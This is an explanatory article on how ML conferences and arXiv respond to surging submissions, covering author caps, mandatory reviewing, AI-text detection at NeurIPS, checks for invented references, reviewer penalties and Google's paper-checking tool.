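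The other limit allowed each author only one paper with no programme committee member among its authors, and it affected more people. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the committee, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as the rest. About 40% of the submissions without a committee member, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors with more than one such paper, and the limit would have removed only some of these. The chairs expected the numbers to be much higher in 2027. They also acknowledged that newcomers could get round the limit by offering authorship to a qualified researcher who had done no work on the paper.

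Random rejection can also remove more papers than necessary. Suppose Ann and Bob are each one paper over the limit and have written one paper together. Rejecting the joint paper brings both within the limit, but a random draw may reject one of Ann's other papers and one of Bob's. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, studied 11 years of ICLR data and found that choosing papers more carefully could avoid up to 19% of the rejections that occur when papers are rejected in order of ID number, as several conferences did in 2025.

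Zhong's *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that submission caps mostly change who is listed as an author, rather than whether the paper is submitted. At ICLR 2025, one author was listed on 42 papers, the most of anyone, but nobody was first author of more than seven. A supervisor near the limit can leave their name off the less important papers, though Zhong acknowledges having no direct evidence that this happens.

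ICLR 2027 had more than twice as many papers under review as the year before. The submission limits did not stop this growth, though it might have been faster without them.

ICLR also requires authors to review. If a paper has any qualified authors, at least one must sign up to review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. If someone with three or more submissions does not finish their reviews on time, ICLR may desk-reject their papers. The reviewing duties were the same in 2026.

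Requiring three reviews per submission supplies roughly as many reviews as papers receive, but only if a different author volunteers for each paper. A researcher who is the only volunteer for ten papers must write six reviews, while those papers need about 30. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle*, a volunteer must write four reviews per paper, up to 16, and larger teams must share out the rest.

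Compulsory reviewing produces more reviewers but not necessarily better ones. Zhong calls it "a slow-acting poison", because some authors contributed only a specialised part of a paper and cannot judge machine learning in general, while others have no time and do the minimum. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) adds that incentives cannot create scarce expertise on demand. Zhong concedes that the system would collapse if everyone could refuse to review, and proposes letting people opt out at a price.

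### arXiv's monthly limit

Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free server where volunteer moderators screen papers but do not peer-review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit up to two papers a month and have up to three active at a time, and rejected papers count. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post against the policy, complains that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, at a time when AI lets people do good research faster. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

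The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to the co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, another record. October is a day longer than September, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the limit slowed the growth.

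### AI-written position papers at NeurIPS

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and declare how they had used it. The chairs argued that AI-written text can differ significantly from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves the checking to reviewers.

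*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the chairs used Pangram's detector to enforce the rule. The detector splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one to which it gives a probability above 75% of containing AI text. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, compared with 8.2% of the previous year's submissions.

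A score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote the whole paper, since a few AI-written sentences may be enough to flag a passage. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share scoring 100% fell to about 2%. Shorter passages also make the detector miss more. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with the longer passages, but only seven scored 90% or more with the shorter ones. The chairs accepted this in order to make fewer false accusations, and set these thresholds:

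| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or several single-author submissions with at least one above 80% | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The author denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had followed the rule |

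The chairs thus desk-rejected 178 papers (18.4%), normally without appeal, and queried another 123 (12.7%).

The detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI text. All 159 papers tested from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored below 50%. Papers that a person wrote and a model polished, which the rule allowed, are harder to classify. To test such cases, the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten human-written 100-word passages in various ways. The detector flagged the forbidden edits but none of the permitted ones, which included heavy rewording and translation.

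Even with no false alarms in ten passages, the true false-alarm rate for any one kind of edit could still be as high as about 26%. Scattered errors would not get a paper rejected, because the detector must flag most of its passages. But if an author polished every paragraph with the same tool, the detector could make the same mistake throughout. The earlier test of five detectors on conference reviews found that they often labelled polished human writing as AI-written.

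Authors who wanted to save a queried paper had until 15 June to provide its version history, showing the text before and after AI edited it. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs argued that authors who use AI heavily should have to prove they used it properly, because reviewers cannot tell responsible from careless use.

This is reasonable as a rule for the future, but the published policy had asked authors only for a declaration, not for a record of their drafts. An honest author who had worked in a single file might have had nothing to show, though the chairs were willing to consider other evidence. Authors normally had no such chance if their paper was among the 178 rejected. ICLR had been more cautious with reviewers and refused to punish anyone on a detector's output alone. NeurIPS does not appear to have published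 the results of the appeals.

### Invented references

It is easier to prove that a reference is made up than that prose was written by AI. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and authors do not always check them. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, reported more than 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The Next Web describes a broader study in which the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

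*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains how the conference looked for invented references. Software extracted every reference and searched for it in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed appeals. It desk-rejected 779 papers for violations of all kinds but did not report how many of these had invented references.

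In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they did not check a model's output. According to CERN Courier (2026), this proof includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. In the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, arXiv argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

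That goes a little far, since a paper can have a false reference and a sound experiment. But readers usually cannot check the experiment, so they must rely on the authors' care. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Authors can also avoid the ban by checking only their references, which would leave any other unchecked text in the paper.

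### Penalties for negligent reviewers

In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR desk-rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors included reviewers who had abandoned their reviews or written extremely poor ones. ICML warned in 2026 that reviewers and area chairs who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected.

Such a threat gives a conference leverage over people who care mainly about their own submissions. But Zhong considers it too harsh for all but the worst and most obvious cases. It does not deter a reviewer who asks for "more experiments" on every paper, and anyone can avoid the penalty by submitting a passable review.

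NeurIPS tried a milder penalty in 2025. Reviewers who had also submitted papers could not read the reviews of their own work until they had finished reviewing. This encourages punctuality with few drawbacks but does not improve the quality of reviews, so NeurIPS also reserved the right to reject the papers of reviewers whose reviewing was especially poor. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) calls the pilot successful, without giving figures, and extends both measures to area chairs.

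### Ratings and credits

A finer system of penalties needs someone to judge the reviews. At TMLR, action editors must rate every review before they can enter a decision, according to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Authors read their reviews closely and could also rate them, but they have a reason to punish criticism. Zhong would therefore let authors report a reviewer, but would penalize the reviewer only if nearly all the other reviewers agreed and the area chair confirmed it. Even neutral raters can reward the wrong things. In the NeurIPS 2022 experiment mentioned earlier, people preferred reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

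Zhong's larger proposal is a currency that researchers earn by reviewing and can spend at several conferences. In Zhong's example, a review earns one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another three. A reviewer could spend five points to skip an assignment, and an author could spend 50 to get an extra expert reviewer on a disputed paper or 100 to register for free.

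Submitting a paper would require a deposit of perhaps ten points, which the authors would lose if the paper was clearly not ready. Zhong argues that reviewers can judge this fairly, because the NeurIPS experiments found that committees agree most about the weakest papers. Unlike a cap on papers per author, the deposit would discourage people from endlessly resubmitting a flawed paper. A fee could have a similar effect, and the AI conference IJCAI charges $100 for a paper if any of its authors has another submission. But Zhong objects that a small fee deters nobody and a large one excludes researchers without funding.

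People could collect points by writing many poor reviews, paying others to write them, or having a model write them. A team could also let one member collect points and add that person as an author on every paper. Zhong would limit how many reviews earn points, require more points each time someone reuses a privilege, deduct the points from the lead authors, and ban transfers between people. Newcomers would start with some points so that they could submit papers.

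No conference appears to have tried the full system, and Zhong thinks a simulation would be too easy to rig to prove anything. TMLR's doubled quota for reviewers is a simple version of the same idea, but it rewards people for being in the reviewer pool, whatever the quality of each review.

### Checking papers before submission

Conferences have also tried to improve papers before reviewers see them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) uses its Gemini models to look for errors in proofs, weak experiments and unclear writing. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) announced a free trial for ICLR 2027. Each author could have one paper checked, and each paper could go through the tool only once. Only the authors saw the feedback.

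The results from earlier conferences are all authors' own reports:

- At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful and 85% said it had made their paper clearer.
- At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.
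- At NeurIPS, 54.4% of respondents reported "an improvement in performance", which could refer to the tool or to their papers.

The ICML answers are the most informative because they describe the work authors did in response to PAT, not just whether they liked it. But authors chose whether to use PAT and whether to answer, and Google staff helped write the announcement that reports these figures. The surveys also do not show whether the revised papers had fewer errors or took less time to review. Andreas and colleagues warn that PAT sometimes misses real flaws and flags correct statements as mistakes, so authors still have to check its advice.
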